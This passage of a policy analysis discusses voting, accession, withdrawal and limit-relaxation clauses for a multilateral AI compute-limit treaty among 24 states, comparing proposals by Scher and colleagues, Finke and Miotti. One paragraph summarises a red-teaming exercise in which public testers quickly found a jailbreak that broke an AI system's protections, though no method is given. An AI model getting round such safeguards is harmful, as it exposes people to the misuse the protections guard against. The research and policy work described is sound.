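A state outside the body can ignore the 24 members' decisions but cannot block them. If the body decides by unanimity, the United States would gain a veto by joining. It could then block any further reduction in the limit, an inspection in Texas, the budget for inspectors or China's application to join. Admitting the United States under this rule would be a mistake that the other 24 members could not correct on their own, because changing the voting rule would also require American consent.

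Scher and colleagues avoid this problem in their draft by requiring only the two-member council to agree to amendments. Other parties may recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years. The 24 states could write a similar rule for latecomers, but the United States is unlikely to accept such a limited role.

It would be more realistic to give the newcomer an ordinary vote and make sure that no single vote can block a decision. The table lists clauses that would do this.

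| What a newcomer might otherwise do | Clause for the founding agreement |
|---|---|
| Block every later reduction | Two-thirds voting from the start, with yearly reductions that continue by default |
| Reopen old decisions | New members accept all decisions in force and cannot exempt themselves from any clause |
| Vote on rules before anyone has checked its data centres | Its vote begins after inspectors have confirmed its list of chips and training runs |
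| Stop an inspection or penalty against itself | The state concerned does not vote |
| Keep a rival out | Three quarters of the members can admit a new state |
| Prevent changes to the voting rules | Four fifths of the members can amend them |

With a two-thirds rule and 25 members, 17 votes are enough to lower the limit, even if the United States and seven other states object. The founders need to adopt these clauses before a large developer applies, because changing the rules during accession talks would look like an attack on the applicant.

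The United States and China may each refuse to join before the other. The members could approve both applications and start both memberships on the same day.

### Leaving the agreement

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may leave a treaty as its text allows, or with the consent of all other parties. If the text has no exit clause, a state normally cannot leave unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. A state can also cite a fundamental change of circumstances, but only one the parties did not foresee. Finke suggests this ground could apply if an outsider gained a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members. The 24 states could not use that argument, because American companies would already be ahead when the states signed.

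Most arms control treaties let a state leave if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. Notice periods vary widely.

| Treaty | Notice | Who has given notice |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | North Korea, though many states don't recognise its exit |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | Nobody |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | The United States, which left in 2002 |
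| Paris Agreement | 1 year, after a first period of three years | The United States, twice |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years, with 1936 as the earliest end | Japan, which ended the treaty for everyone |

Scher and colleagues propose that a state give 12 months' notice before leaving. During that time, it must help the other parties make sure that it cannot train dangerous models afterwards. Under the other parties' supervision, it must give up or permanently disable its advanced chip-making equipment and every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents. Even after it leaves, the other parties may use force if it tries to develop superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say they could find no earlier exit clause that demands as much.

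Finke recommends four months' notice and no such duties. Four months is the shortest time in which a frontier data centre has been built so far. On 1 January, an outsider might start building a site that would put it level with the members. The table shows what happens if a member gives notice on the same day.

| Notice period | The outsider builds in 4 months | The outsider builds in 12 months |
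|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Both can start training on 1 May | The leaving state can start 8 months earlier |
| 12 months | The leaving state must wait 8 months longer | Both can start after a year |

Four months is a rather short notice period. Finke cites a study of 86 international agreements in which only about 28% had notice periods of four months or less. Finke accepts that the recommendation depends on members having no reliable way to predict or prevent an outsider's new data centres. If large-scale monitoring gave members earlier warning, the notice period could be longer.

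Scher and colleagues expect almost no outsiders capable of developing frontier AI, so they worry most about a member that leaves and draws others into a race. Finke assumes that some capable outsiders remain and that members cannot switch off each other's chips, so a government with no legal way out might cheat. If no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, Finke would be stricter than Scher and colleagues and would not recommend an exit clause at all.

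Neither approach suits the 24 states. Finke's four months are meant to protect a lead that these states would not have. The duty to disable chips would leave a departing member worse off than a state that had never joined, which is a strong reason not to join. For the Netherlands, the duty to give up chip-making equipment might cover the machines in ASML's factory.

Twelve months' notice without the duty to disable chips seems a better compromise. The eight extra months would do little harm to a member that was already losing the race, and they would give the others time to replace the money and inspectors it provided. The limit should apply to any run the leaving state starts during the notice period. The leaving state should lose access to the joint computing centre immediately, and its officials should remain bound by secrecy after it leaves.

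Members may also want to leave only part of the agreement. The 24 states could put trade measures in a separate protocol that members can leave with three months' notice, which would avoid the all-or-nothing choice that Leicht criticises in the ControlAI plan. South Korea could then drop an embargo under American pressure and still accept inspections at home.

The founders should also decide what happens when membership falls below the starting condition. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not end for that reason alone unless its text provides for it. If India left the ControlAI coalition after helping to start it, the EU and its five partners would have only 9% of the world's population but would still have to apply the trade restrictions. A clause could suspend those restrictions whenever the members no longer met the 20% condition.

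### When members may raise the limit

Members may eventually want to allow larger training runs without leaving the agreement. Finke calls the test for allowing them a *relaxation condition*, and expects members to raise the limit gradually. None of the existing treaties Finke surveyed specifies when its restrictions have achieved their purpose and should end. The table gives Finke's ratings of several possible conditions. Accuracy is how well a condition reflects the real danger, and freedom is how much control governments keep over their own policy.

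| Condition for raising the limit | Accuracy | Ease of checking | Freedom for governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |

Finke gives accuracy the most weight, followed by freedom and then ease of checking. A fixed end date for the limit does badly because companies can buy chips and prepare their largest runs for that day. A period without incidents would be weak evidence that larger models are safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident on purpose. It would be even weaker evidence for the 24 states, since most incidents would probably involve outsiders' models, which their limit does not cover.

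Progress in safety is the best measure in principle, but members would have to agree on a test. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system give harmful answers. No tester found a method that worked on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people found one within five days. If members had raised the limit after the first result, they would have relied on a protection that the public then broke.

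Because such tests are still immature, Finke would apply the compute limit for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing it. These would have to cover AI systems beyond human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

A limit that expires after five years unless it is extended favors governments that want larger training runs. If an extension needed everyone's consent, any one of those governments could end the limit by refusing. Finke suggests that the agreement of a chosen group of parties could be enough to extend it. The 24 states could instead agree that the limit stays in force after five years unless 18 of them vote to raise it, and that the secretariat must publish a safety assessment before the vote.

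Miotti would let the future agency lift the ban once it had "compelling evidence" that it could build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The agency's experts would be harder to lobby than governments. But the agency would both judge the evidence and build the technology, which is a serious conflict of interest.

Members can also relax the rules without raising the official limit, by stopping its scheduled yearly reduction while methods improve. In the 24-state example, raising the limit takes 18 votes but stopping the reduction takes only 13, so 13 states could allow a ninefold increase in effective compute over two years. Stopping the reduction two years in a row should therefore also need 18 votes.

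Some members will want the limit to rise automatically when outsiders train larger models. The London naval treaty of 1936 had a similar clause. Britain, the United States and France agreed to limit their battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns, but Japan refused to sign. The treaty therefore allowed 16-inch guns from 1937, and in 1938 the three governments raised the weight limit to 45,000 tons because they suspected Japan was building larger ships. In a compute agreement, such a clause could remove the limit on the first day, because American companies already have the chips for runs far above 10^25 FLOP.
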